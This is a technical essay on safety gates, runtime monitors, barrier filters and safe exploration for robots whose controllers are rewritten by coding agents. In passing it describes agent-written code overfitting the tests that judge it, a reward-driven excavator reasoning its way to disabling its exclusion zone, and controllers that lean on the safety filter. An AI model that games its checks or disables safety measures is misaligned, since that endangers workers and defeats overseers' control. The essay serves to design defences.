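A second model, the Manager, reviews each patch and decides whether to release it. It rejected one version before any trial because, when a recovery movement failed, the code skipped checking whether both arms were empty and clear of obstacles, which was when those checks mattered most. In another experiment, a single agent that judged its own attempts solved 9 of 50 simulated tasks, while a team with a separate Reviewer solved 36. But the same language model filled all the roles, so the reviewer may miss the same hazards as the patch's author.

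### 104 runs on a physical robot

Wen and colleagues developed the skills on a wheeled robot with one arm that picked up objects from a floor and put them in containers. It made 104 runs, totaling 24 hours of operation. The code could change between runs but not during one.

Progress was uneven across the ten runs that the researchers charted. The earliest run ended with no objects in their containers. Later runs completed the whole job, but one run after that placed only a single object. The chart does not give a rate of improvement, because the researchers chose the runs afterwards and the objects varied. In a separate demonstration, the robot placed all nine objects in two differently arranged scenes without any change to its code.

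In run 25, the robot held a food wrapper in front of the correct bin but never let go. Its arm had reached the right position, but a movement function reported a miss of 5.2 centimetres. A patch made the robot measure its position again before treating such a report as a failure. The patch passed more than 1,100 software tests and a replay of the last four runs, and the next placement succeeded.

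The replay feeds recorded images and measurements to the new code, so the robot does not have to repeat the jobs. This works well for checking how the code interprets camera images. But once the new code orders a different movement, the recording no longer matches what would happen. A replay could show that the look-again routine picks a clearer image of the rock, but not how the soil would react to digging from the side.

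After run 33, the replay also provided little evidence about whether the patch preserved what already worked, because all four recorded runs had ended in failure. That evidence had to come from the software tests. In simulation, the gate could release a skill that succeeded in two of three trials, and one released skill for pressing a bell had failed one of its three. That standard may be acceptable for pressing a bell, but it requires far too little evidence for a skill that controls a heavy machine.

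Of 53 classified events that led to revisions, four required knowledge that the system could not get from its own records. An operator had to supply a speed limit of two centimetres per second for approaching an object. After one item landed outside its container, an operator decided that a person must reset the scene before the robot continues. The software stored these corrections as permanent rules or tests. All four were judgements about safe speeds and when to stop, and on a building site, gaps in such knowledge could be the most dangerous.

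### What tests and simulations miss

A gate can also consist almost entirely of tests. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) had language models write controllers that steer a simulated two-wheeled robot around fixed obstacles. The first tests examine the program's text, for example to find forbidden software libraries. Others call single functions and check, for instance, that no point on a planned route lies inside an obstacle. The last tests run whole drives, and on a flat map the robot must come within 20 pixels of its goal in 2,500 steps without a collision.

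If a controller fails, a second language model reads the test results and edits the code. If the edited version also fails, the second model adds rules to the prompt, and the first model writes a new controller. In one run, the first controller came no closer than 102.5 pixels to the goal, and the edited version no closer than 199.9. The new rules included a manoeuvre for getting unstuck after 25 steps without progress. The next controller passed after one edit.

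With the two most successful models on the flat map, 45% of the controllers passed every test, and all five runs produced a passing controller by the fifth round. This gate checks much more than the one in Kumar's experiments, which only checked that new code would load. But the same tests guided the repairs and determined when the work was finished, so a controller may pass because it suits those tests. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the agent. Even hidden tests cover only the situations their designers include, and these experiments included no moving obstacles.

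Engineers can test far more situations in simulation, including dangerous ones, but the results depend on how well the simulator represents the machine and the ground. In *A High-Fidelity Digital Twin for Robotic Manipulation Based on 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), a robot arm rearranged objects successfully in every simulated trial and in nine of ten real ones. It failed once, while trying to grasp a cube 2.5 centimetres wide. The simulated and real results agreed closely, but these trials used solid objects on a table. For an excavator's digital twin, a scan can supply the shape of a trench but not the strength of the soil behind its walls. Engineers can simulate the routine over a wide range of soil strengths and reject it if any run ends in a collapse. This helps only if the real soil lies within that range and the simulator models collapse correctly.

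### Model checking

A model checker examines every sequence of events that a simplified model allows, while a test follows only one. For the look-again routine, the model might divide the positions of the boom, stick and bucket into 20 steps each and the cab's direction into 36, and give the routine five stages. That makes 1,440,000 combinations, few enough for a computer to search. If the software finds a forbidden state that the routine can reach, it lists the events that lead to it. For example, the camera might stop responding just after the arm has drawn back, and the routine might then approach the place where the rock used to be. Engineers might run thousands of tests without encountering that sequence.

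RoboSAPIENS uses model checking on designs written in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. The result applies to the real robot only if the code matches the diagram and the diagram includes everything relevant. Baxter and colleagues reduce the risk of a mismatch by generating part of the code from the diagram, though people still wrote the parts that analysed the laser data and made the plans. The diagram can still omit a relevant hazard, and if it has no state for a collapsing trench wall, model checking cannot find a collapse.

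### Proof-carrying code and the Gödel machine

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases, including every possible value of a measurement. A gate can require such a proof by using proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s.

Engineers first store a safety rule on the robot. When new code arrives, a small program on the robot derives a logical formula from the code and the rule. If the formula is true, the code obeys the rule. Whoever wrote the code has to prove the formula, and a small checker on the robot checks each step of the proof. This method doesn't require trusting the code's author, so a coding agent could write both the code and the proof.

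Suppose the rule says that the code must never command a bucket speed above 1.5 metres per second, and the new code calculates the speed v from the remaining distance d:

v = 0.8 · d

if v > 1.5, then v = 1.5

The formula has one part for each way through the code:

(0.8d > 1.5 ⇒ 1.5 ≤ 1.5) and (0.8d ≤ 1.5 ⇒ 0.8d ≤ 1.5)

Both parts are true for every d, and the proof is trivial. If the agent deletes the second line of code, the formula becomes 0.8d ≤ 1.5 for every d. This is false when d is above 1.875 metres, so no valid proof exists and the robot rejects the code. The robot also rejects the code if someone makes it unsafe after the author has proved it safe, because the robot derives the formula from the code it received.

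The proof shows only that the code follows the rule, not that 1.5 metres per second is slow enough with a full bucket on a slope. A rule about the trench wall would need assumptions about the soil, and the proof would guarantee nothing if they were false. The guarantee also depends on the checker and the program that derives the formula working correctly, so both belong in the protected core.

In 2003, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more radical use of proof in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof search. It makes a change only after proving that it can expect more reward from the change than from continuing to search. The proofs rely on axioms that describe the program, its hardware and its surroundings, and nobody can write complete axioms for a building site. The choice of reward matters just as much, because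 an excavator rewarded only for the rocks it removed per hour might prove that switching off its exclusion zone was an improvement.

Proof-carrying code suits a construction machine better because people choose the rule and the robot cannot replace the checker. For the look-again routine, engineers might require a proof that it obeys the speed limit, model checking to verify the order of its steps, and many runs on the digital twin to check for collisions. Even then, it would be sensible to run the routine first on open ground with nobody nearby, because the TurtleBot trials show how much a simulation can leave out.

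### Choosing the moment and transferring the state

An approved routine can still cause an accident if the software installs it while the bucket is full and the cab is turning. The excavator should wait until the bucket is empty and on the ground and nobody is inside the exclusion zone. Just before installation, the protected core should also check that the gate's assumptions still hold. For example, if someone has parked a truck beside the trench since the last scan, the tests in the twin did not include it.

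The new controller may need information that the old one built up while it was running. When a PID controller raises a heavy boom at a steady speed, for example, the current error is close to zero and nearly all of the valve command comes from the integral term. If a new controller took over with an integral of zero, the command would drop and the boom would stop with a jerk. To avoid this, the software can choose a starting value I₀ that makes the new command equal to the old one, u:

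I₀ = (u − Kp · e − Kd · de/dt) / Ki

This formula uses the new controller's gains. Code written by a coding agent may store its information in a different form, with nothing that corresponds to the old integral. In that case, it is safer to start the new code with the machine at rest, when the correct starting values are known.

The new program also needs information about physical objects, such as anything the robot is holding. In run 99 of the RoboRSI trials, the task ended while the robot was still holding an item, which it later lost while waiting at its dock. An operator then added a rule that the robot must keep the same grip after a task stops, and must freeze and ask for confirmation if it loses its hold. An excavator holding a pipe would need a similar rule whenever its software changed.

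### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback means returning to the previous version when a new one performs badly. The robot has to keep the old code together with the settings and data formats that the code requires. The protected core should carry out the rollback, because a faulty new version might otherwise block it.

Rolling back a change restores the old software but doesn't repair physical damage to the site. If the look-again routine makes a trench wall collapse, the old routine will resume at a trench whose shape has changed, possibly with an outdated scan and a weakened edge under the excavator's tracks. After physical damage, the machine should stop until someone has inspected the ground. Software companies' practice of releasing imperfect updates that they can withdraw within minutes is a poor guide for changes whose failures nobody can undo.

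### Switching too often

Returning to the old controller is another switch, and a machine that alternates quickly between two stable controllers can become unstable. Let p be the position error of an excavator's boom and q that of its stick, in centimetres. In this invented example, controller A changes the errors at each step to

p' = 0.5p + 2q and q' = 0.5q

and controller B changes them to

p' = 0.5p and q' = 2p + 0.5q

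Controller A halves the stick's error but disturbs the boom while doing so. Suppose the boom starts with no error and the stick with an error of 1. If A runs alone, the boom's error rises to 2 and then dies away, and after ten steps both errors are below 0.04. Controller B behaves in the same way with the two joints exchanged. But if the machine switches at every step, the errors grow:

| Step | Controller | Boom error (cm) | Stick error (cm) |
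|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | B | 4.5 | 19.06 |

Each controller needs several steps to remove the disturbance it causes, and the switch comes before it has finished. This could happen on a site if an excavator was digging along the boundary between clay and gravel, and its sensor readings kept crossing the threshold for switching between its clay and gravel routines.

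The remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the machine may not switch again. Suppose that, under either controller, the size of the error after t seconds is at most C · e^(−λt) times its size at the switch. C describes how much the error can grow at first, and λ how quickly it dies away. Every period between switches then reduces the error if the dwell time τ satisfies

τ > ln(C) / λ

With C = 5 and λ = 0.5 per second, the machine has to wait at least 3.2 seconds. In the boom-and-stick example, five steps are enough. Engineers need values of C and λ that hold for both controllers and for every load the machine may carry. Nobody knows these values yet for a controller that a coding agent has just written, so the gate would have to establish them before allowing the robot to switch freely.

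A dwell time must never delay the switch to the fallback controller, which may have to take over at once to prevent an accident. The wait should apply to the switch back, so that the fallback controller keeps running the machine until it has settled.

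## Monitoring the robot while it moves

A change gate checks new code before the robot uses it, but it can miss anything that its tests and models leave out. A runtime monitor, such as the trustworthiness checker in RoboSAPIENS, checks the machine's actual state many times a second while the code runs and intervenes when the code is about to break a stated condition. Because the monitor does not have to analyse the new code, it could let a robot run a controller that nobody has verified. But the monitor needs a correct figure for how the machine will respond to an intervention, and on a building site the weather can change that figure.

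### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind began with a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department found a better production process that needed only minor software changes. The plant never adopted it because the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production completely, and the line manager did not want to try again.

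Critical systems often ran the same program on several computers and used the majority's output, but this did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the system uses the faulty output. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture runs a new controller, which can be complex and unverified, alongside a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified. A monitor lets the new controller run the machine as long as the machine stays within safe limits, however much the two controllers' commands differ. The new controller communicates with the rest of the system only through the trusted part of the software. That part can also have priority on the processor, so a new program stuck in a loop cannot keep the fallback from running.

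The system replaces software in stages. The new program starts alongside the old one and receives the same kind of data, but its commands do not reach the machine. Once the new program's output has settled, the system turns off the old program's output and turns on the new one's. On an excavator, engineers could use the first stage to see what commands a new digging routine would send, but not how the soil would react.

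Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it was running and insert any bugs they liked, and report that these changes could improve the control but not make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the architecture to a process that deposits thin films on semiconductors. *Hybrid Cyberphysical System Verification with Simplex Using Discrete Abstractions* (Bak, Greer and Mitra, 2010) describes work with the manufacturer John Deere to apply it to an off-road vehicle, and proves that the vehicle's decision module switches correctly and on time.

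### The switching rule

A monitor that intervenes only after the robot breaks a rule is too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but it is already outside its safe set because no brake could stop it in time.

In the Simplex architecture, the safe set depends on the fallback controller. Let R be the set of states from which this fallback can keep the machine out of every listed hazard. A better controller might avoid the hazards from a state outside R, but the system can only switch to the fallback it has.

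The monitor checks the state at regular intervals, and between two checks the new controller may do the worst thing it can. The rule is therefore:

- If every state the machine could reach before the next check lies in R, let the new controller continue.
- Otherwise, switch to the fallback controller now.

Suppose the machine starts in R. The monitor lets the new controller continue only if the machine will still be in R at the next check. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback while the machine is in R, and the fallback can keep it safe from there. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the machine never leaves R.

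This argument does not depend on the new controller's code. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers do not have to repeat the verification when that controller changes, which makes the approach attractive for a robot that rewrites its own controller.

Engineers sometimes simplify the rule. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a real pendulum with a neural network and a simple fallback controller. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region where the fallback is certain to recover it. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls to 0.1. This wide gap prevents rapid switching.

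Nesti and colleagues' monitor uses the current state, not the worst state possible at the next check. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting that worst state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the region was already cautious, and the pendulum had no problems in extensive experiments. With a check every two milliseconds, this seems a fair choice for a pendulum. It may not be for a vehicle, which can cover a good part of its stopping distance between two checks.

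### A carrier on dry ground and wet clay

Consider a tracked carrier, a low vehicle that moves material around a site, with a top speed of 2 m/s. Its fallback controller brakes to a stop. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the carrier at 2 m/s². If v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate, the carrier needs a distance of

D = v · t + v² / (2a) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 metres

When the carrier is at top speed, R therefore contains every position at least 1.6 metres from an obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the carrier can move 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch as soon as it measures a gap of less than 1.8 metres.

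On wet clay, the tracks slip and the carrier slows at only 1 m/s²:

D = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 metres

A monitor built on the first figure still waits until the gap is between 1.6 and 1.8 metres. The carrier then brakes as hard as it can but hits the obstacle at 1.3 to 1.4 m/s. The new controller does nothing unusual, the monitor follows its rule and the brakes work, so the collision is due only to the wrong value of *a*.

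Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha describe the same weakness in *RSimplex*. A physical failure can change how a machine responds, and a Simplex design made for the intact machine may no longer work. Wet clay has the same effect on the calculation, even though nothing in the machine has failed.

Engineers can assume the worst surface everywhere, but the carrier then stops a metre too early on dry ground. Or the carrier can measure its braking on the site, if it has a safe way to do so. Nesti and colleagues took an approach between these two with a small rover that drives along corridors. Its wheels slid on the smooth floor, so they determined by experiment the distances at which it must slow to 1.5 m/s, slow to 1 m/s and stop. These distances suit that floor, and other ground would need new tests.

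### Changing a command as little as possible

The carrier's monitor does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully, whereas a command filter intervenes earlier and more gently. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that measures how far the machine is from the edge of its safe set. The safe set is all states where h ≥ 0.

For the carrier, let p be the gap and v the speed at the moment when a new command takes effect, 0.3 seconds from now. A suitable function is

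h = p − v² / (2a)

This is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. To keep h from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Engineers choose the positive number α. If α is 1 per second and there is a metre to spare, h may fall by at most one metre per second. With ten centimetres to spare, the limit is ten centimetres per second, and with nothing to spare, h must not fall at all.

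The gap shrinks at the speed v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so

dh/dt = −v − v · u / a

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration allowed:

u ≤ a · (α · h / v − 1)

At h = 0 the limit is −a, which is full braking. The brakes can deliver this, so h meets the requirement for a control barrier function that some available command satisfies the condition from every state in the safe set. The gap p alone would not qualify, because a carrier that reaches p = 0 at 2 m/s cannot immediately stop the gap from shrinking.

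The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the new controller wants:

minimise (u − u_wanted)², subject to the limit on u

When there is only one command, the result is the smaller of the two values. The table shows the limit for a carrier travelling at 2 m/s on dry ground, with α = 1.

| Gap now (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
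| 3.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| 1.6 | 0 | −2.0 |

The carrier starts to slow at 3.6 metres, so it would never reach the bottom rows at full speed. With α = 2, it would start to slow at 2.6 metres and brake harder. As α increases, the filter behaves more like the Simplex switch.

A wrong value of a matters here too, but its effect depends on α. With α = 1, the filter rarely commands braking above 1 m/s², so the carrier would stop in time even on wet clay. With α = 2, the filter soon commands harder braking than the clay allows, and the carrier hits the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s. A low α therefore leaves some room for error, but it would not help if someone stepped out two metres in front of the carrier, because no setting could stop it in that distance on wet clay.

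An arm needs a condition for each of many points on its surface, and the filter adjusts all the joint speeds together. Each condition is linear in those speeds, so standard software can find the closest permitted combination quickly. If a bucket is moving diagonally towards a wall, the filter reduces its speed towards the wall and leaves its speed along the wall unchanged. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on such filters, credits barrier functions with fast computation and little interference.

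The hard part is finding h. This takes one line of algebra for the carrier, but it is a research problem for an excavator whose joints share hydraulic flow and which has a load swinging from its bucket.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a machine could reach under a range of conditions. If the carrier's braking rate could be anywhere from 1 to 2 m/s², it will stop between 1.6 and 2.6 metres ahead, so the monitor has to check that the whole 2.6 metres is clear. For more complicated machines, the software approximates the set of reachable states and makes it somewhat too large, so the machine leaves more room than it needs but the monitor does not miss a possible collision.

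The calculation can also run backwards. It starts from the collisions and finds all earlier states from which no available command would avoid them. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set, so the machine never has to stop earlier than necessary. *Safe operation region estimation and certification* extends this method to incomplete models. It always assumes the worst case for the missing behaviour, as well as for outside disturbances such as wind.

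A barrier function takes little computation to evaluate, but it covers only the safe set that someone has managed to describe, which may be much smaller than the true safe set. Reachability analysis can find the true set, but it takes far more computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of variables. If the software divides each variable into 100 steps, the carrier's two variables, gap and speed, give 10,000 combinations. An excavator with five joints has ten variables, a position and a speed for each joint, which give 10²⁰ combinations.

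Hobbs and colleagues describe a less computationally demanding version for complex machines. The monitor simulates only the fallback manoeuvre, starting from the current state, and checks that it avoids every hazard and ends somewhere known to be safe. A long manoeuvre is harder to predict accurately, so this method works best for machines that can reach safety quickly.

### An arm that verifies each motion

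Althoff, Giusti and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used reachability analysis for robot arms that workers assemble from modules (*Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, *Science Robotics*, 2019). As on the CONCERT robot, software builds a model of the whole arm from data stored in each module. It also generates the code that controls the arm's motion. This code follows fixed recipes and does not plan tasks, so the method is much more limited than a coding agent that can program freely.

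The modules fit together in too many ways for engineers to verify every arm in advance. Each arm therefore verifies its own motions as it works:

1. It plans the next short stretch of movement, along with a fail-safe manoeuvre that would bring it to rest from the end of that stretch.
2. It calculates all the space that people nearby could occupy during that time, using limits on how far, how fast and with what acceleration a human body can move.
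3. It carries out the stretch only if neither the stretch nor the manoeuvre enters that space.
4. While moving, it tries to verify the next stretch. If it does not succeed in time, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre that it has already verified.

The proof has the same structure as the one for the switching rule. The arm stays safe wherever the planned path comes from, even if the computer that plans new paths breaks down, because the verified manoeuvre is already in the arm's memory. The calculation took 4 or about 124 microseconds, depending on the method, not counting the time to process sensor data. The proof guarantees that the arm will be at rest before anyone touches it, but a person can still walk into the stationary arm.

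In a user study, 30 people fetched jigsaw pieces from a table where the arm was working. The self-verifying arm spent 36% less time idle than an arm that stopped whenever a person entered its workspace. The Robot Report's *Researchers building modular, self-programming robots to improve HRI* (2019) instead reported that the robots finish their tasks in 36% less time, a much larger claim. If an arm stood idle for 20% of a shift, cutting its idle time by 36% would leave it idle for 12.8% of the shift and raise its working time by only 9%. The researchers did not reassemble the arm during the study, so they tested the motion checks but not their combination with a newly generated controller.

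The benefit would probably be smaller for heavy machines. An arm that stops within a fraction of a second only has to avoid a small space around each person. The carrier takes 1.3 seconds to stop on dry ground, during which someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.1 metres. On wet clay it takes 2.3 seconds, and the person covers 3.7 metres.

### Filters around learned controllers

Since 2025, several groups have put monitors and filters around neural networks on real robots. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network ran in one isolated part of the computer, while the monitor, the fallback and the connection to the motors were in another. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the speeds the network commanded. The monitor reduced them near the walls, and the rover reached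 the end of the corridor without colliding.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) filters a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Depth cameras supply a map of the occupied space, and the software uses it to calculate h by solving an equation whose solution is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. The filter applies the barrier condition to points all over the arm and adds points when the gripper picks something up. This is a considerable improvement on SafeHarness's route check, which covers only the gripper and its load.

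On a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks. The team then ran it on a real arm in cluttered scenes, with moving obstacles and people interfering. The filter has a mathematical proof of safety, but about one simulated episode in 11 still ended in a collision. The proof assumes that the map shows every obstacle at its full size or larger and that the arm closely follows its commanded speeds, and these assumptions evidently did not always hold.

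For some hazards, nobody can write down h. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports tests of a learned function on a robot arm that had to move a bag without spilling its contents. A switching filter allowed very little movement, while the barrier filter was less restrictive. When a learned policy controlled the robot, the barrier filter removed the unsafe behaviour. However, from one of three starting positions, it sometimes pushed the robot into situations unlike those in the policy's training, and the robot then completed fewer tasks. There is also no proof that a learned function is correct.

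*Human-Aware Safe Robot Control and Monitoring System* (2024) describes a mobile robot for construction sites that has cameras facing in all directions and slows or stops depending on its distance from the nearest worker. Its developers tested it on a mock residential site and report that the approach shows potential.

None of these controllers rewrote itself between runs. The 1995 pendulum demonstration, in which the audience inserted bugs, is closer to a coding agent because its code was changed, but a pendulum's fallback is unusually easy to verify.

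### How often the monitor has to act

The proof for the switching rule does not depend on the new controller, but the accident rate does. Real monitors sometimes fail because a sensor is dirty or the ground is softer than expected. If the new controller needs the monitor r times an hour, and the monitor fails on a fraction q of those occasions, the accident rate is

r · q per hour

Suppose the monitor fails once in 10,000 interventions. With a good controller, it has to intervene once in 100 hours, so there is one accident in a million hours. If a coding agent then installs a controller that requires ten interventions an hour, the rate rises to one accident in 1,000 hours, even though the monitor is unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues say a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

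A monitor can intervene often without putting the robot in danger. In *Programming Safe Robotics Systems*, Desai, Qadeer and Seshia flew a drone between several points using motion software they did not trust. At high speed the drone overshot its turns and could have hit obstacles. The monitor predicted when the drone was about to leave a permitted corridor, handed control to a recovery program and later returned it to the untrusted software. This happened several times on one flight, and the drone completed its mission.

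A safety function can also interfere with another safety function or with the planner. In a 2007 race for driverless vehicles, a van called Alice began stuttering in the middle of a busy intersection during a left turn because its obstacle avoidance, which braked quickly, did not work properly with its slower path planner. Murray and co-authors at Caltech, which built the van, note that the defect had not appeared in more than 300 miles of test driving.

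When a robot rewrites its own code, the number of interventions per hour is worth recording for each version. A sharp rise is a reason to go back to the previous version, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Braking is a good fallback for a carrier on level ground, but on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. A six-degree slope reduces the carrier's deceleration by about 1 m/s², which is half of its braking capacity on dry ground and all of it on wet clay. On wet clay, the monitor would therefore be unable to stop the carrier from sliding to the bottom.

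A suspended load continues to move after the machine has stopped. If the tip of a boom moves at speed v and stops abruptly, a load on a rope of length L swings out by roughly

x = v · √(L / g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 1 m/s with a five-metre rope, the load swings 0.7 metres past the point where the tip stopped, then back. It may hit someone the boom would have missed. Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2021) also quotes an industry view that stopping an automated off-road vehicle is not always the right response.

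A fallback can also keep the machine moving. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling and a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. They also describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn in 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet until an automatic system rolled it level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

For the suspended load, the fallback could slow the boom steadily over one full swing of the load, which takes 4.5 seconds with a five-metre rope. In theory, the load then hangs still when the boom stops. The boom travels another 2.2 metres while it slows, so the monitor has to keep this space clear for as long as the machine carries the load. If the space is not available, the machine should not pick up the load.

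No fallback works once the carrier is on the slope either, so the monitor has to prevent it from driving onto wet clay that steep. This answers the objection in principle, but it turns a simple rule about distance into rules about routes, loads and ground conditions, and engineers have to verify a fallback for each. There may also be little time to bring the machine back to safety. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing fallback controllers set no deadline for doing so.

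### Unnecessary stops

A monitor that assumes the worst about the ground and everyone nearby will often stop a machine that was in no danger, which gives engineers a reason to weaken it. Nesti and colleagues made the zones at the sides of their rover smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false alarms.

The researchers considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The smaller zones still worked when the researchers doubled the network's speed, but a new controller without a speed limit might be too fast for them. If a robot can rewrite its controller, the protected core should enforce every limit that the monitor relies on.

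Better information reduces unnecessary stops without weakening the monitor. Althoff's arm spent less time idle because it calculated where people could get to, and a carrier that had measured its braking distance on dry ground could safely use that shorter distance there. Barrier functions instead slow the robot early, which disrupts the work less than an emergency stop.

### Hazards that the sensors miss

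A monitor can respond only to what its sensors detect. Nesti and colleagues' monitor reduces the laser scan to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side, and ignores everything above the height of the rover. This is enough in a corridor, but a carrier on a building site might miss a thin steel bar between two of those directions.

Engineers can partly compensate by treating any space that the sensors cannot see as occupied. On wet clay, a carrier that can see only 1.6 metres ahead at a blind corner would then have to slow to about 1.5 m/s. At that speed it could stop before hitting a pallet behind the corner, but it would have to move much more slowly to protect a person walking out. On a dusty or cluttered site, the rule might stop the machine entirely. For buried hazards, the monitor still depends on plans and surveys that people made beforehand.

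### Finding another way

A filter chooses the permitted command nearest to the original one, which may not get the robot to its target. If a wall stands between the bucket and its target, the filter slows the bucket as it approaches the wall and then holds it there. Going around the wall would require a large change to the command, because the bucket would first have to move away from the target.

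Wilkinson and colleagues reduce one form of this problem by treating the policy's output as a path to follow, so that the arm returns to the path after avoiding an obstacle. Citing earlier work, they warn that filtering each movement separately risks losing track of what the policy was trying to do. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied demonstrations for policies that must work with a filter. When the way is completely blocked, something else has to make a new plan, as the agent in SafeHarness did each time the software rejected its route.

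A coding agent could rewrite the controller well, provided it knows what the safety filter did. If its log shows only that the machine's bucket stopped safely in front of a wall, a controller that drives the bucket towards walls at full speed will look like a good one, and later versions may rely on the filter to brake. The log should therefore contain both the command the controller issued and the command the machine received, and the agent's score should count each filter intervention as a fault.

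## Exploring unknown ground safely

The carrier in the stopping example needs an extra metre to stop on wet clay. On an unmapped site, a robot may have to measure figures like this itself before its monitor can allow for them. It has to brake to learn how well its brakes work, and it has to put some weight on a bank to learn whether the bank will hold it.

Safe exploration means gathering such information without leaving the states believed safe. This is difficult because the robot does not know where the safe region ends, and trial and error, the usual way to learn, finds the edge by crossing it. The robot has to estimate where the edge lies from trials that stay inside the region, so it needs some knowledge to start with. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can certify any behaviour as safe without assumptions about how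 the system responds.

### Why a penalty does not prevent accidents

In reinforcement learning, subtracting points for accidents discourages them but doesn't rule them out. Suppose an excavator earns 10 points for each slow scoop, which never hits a buried pipe, and 12 points for each fast scoop, which hits a pipe once in 1,000 scoops. If each hit subtracts 1,000 points, fast digging still averages 11 points per scoop, so the software will learn to dig fast.

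With a penalty of 10,000 points, fast digging averages 2 points and slow digging is clearly better. But the software learns about the penalty only when the bucket hits a pipe, which takes 1,000 fast scoops on average, and until then fast digging looks better. A larger penalty therefore can't prevent the first accident and only changes what the excavator does afterward.

### Limits on the average and limits at every step

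Constrained reinforcement learning keeps accidents out of the reward. The software records a separate cost, and engineers set a limit d on it:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

The robot can no longer make up for an accident by digging faster. However, Vignola and colleagues note that many of these algorithms may exceed the limit while learning and meet it only once they have finished.

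The limit also applies to the average cost per run. If the cost is the energy lost in collisions, a limit of 10 joules per run allows a light bump in every run, or one 1,000-joule crash in 100 runs. If the cost is 1 for any accident and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.001 keeps the risk in each run to one in 1,000, but allows one accident on average over 1,000 learning runs.

A stricter requirement applies at every step. Let g(x) be the margin in state x, such as the distance to the edge of an exclusion zone. Then

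g(x) ≥ 0 at every step of every run, with probability at least 1 − δ

where δ is a small number that engineers choose. A limit on the average suits wear or fuel use. Around people, a building site needs the limit at every step, which is harder to guarantee while the robot is still learning.

### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that finds good settings for a machine while trying only settings that are likely to be safe. Each trial of a setting x gives a noisy measurement of an unknown function f(x), and f(x) must be at least h, the safety threshold, for every setting the algorithm tries.

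The algorithm starts from at least one setting that people already know is safe. It fits a Gaussian process to the measurements. This statistical model predicts f for every setting, with an error band that is narrow near past trials and wide far from them. If μ is the prediction, σ its uncertainty and β a number that sets how cautious the band is, the worst plausible value is

lower(x) = μ(x) − β · σ(x)

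SafeOpt also needs a limit L on how fast f can change from one setting to the next, called a Lipschitz constant. It certifies a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already certified satisfies

lower(x) − L · |x′ − x| ≥ h

Even if f is as low at x as the data allow and falls as steeply as possible between x and x′, it is still above the threshold at x′.

For each trial, SafeOpt considers the certified settings that might be the best and those whose measurement might certify new settings, then picks the one with the widest error band. A simpler version that always tried the most promising certified setting sometimes got stuck because it never tested the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe region that would have let it certify better ones.

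Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt comes as close as required to the best setting it can safely reach. The proof assumes that f does not change, that L is correct, that the noise is bounded, and that engineers know a limit on how irregular f is overall. In tests on recorded data, including muscle responses to spinal stimulation in rats, SafeOpt very rarely chose an unsafe setting, while a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon chose one.

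### A worked example with speed

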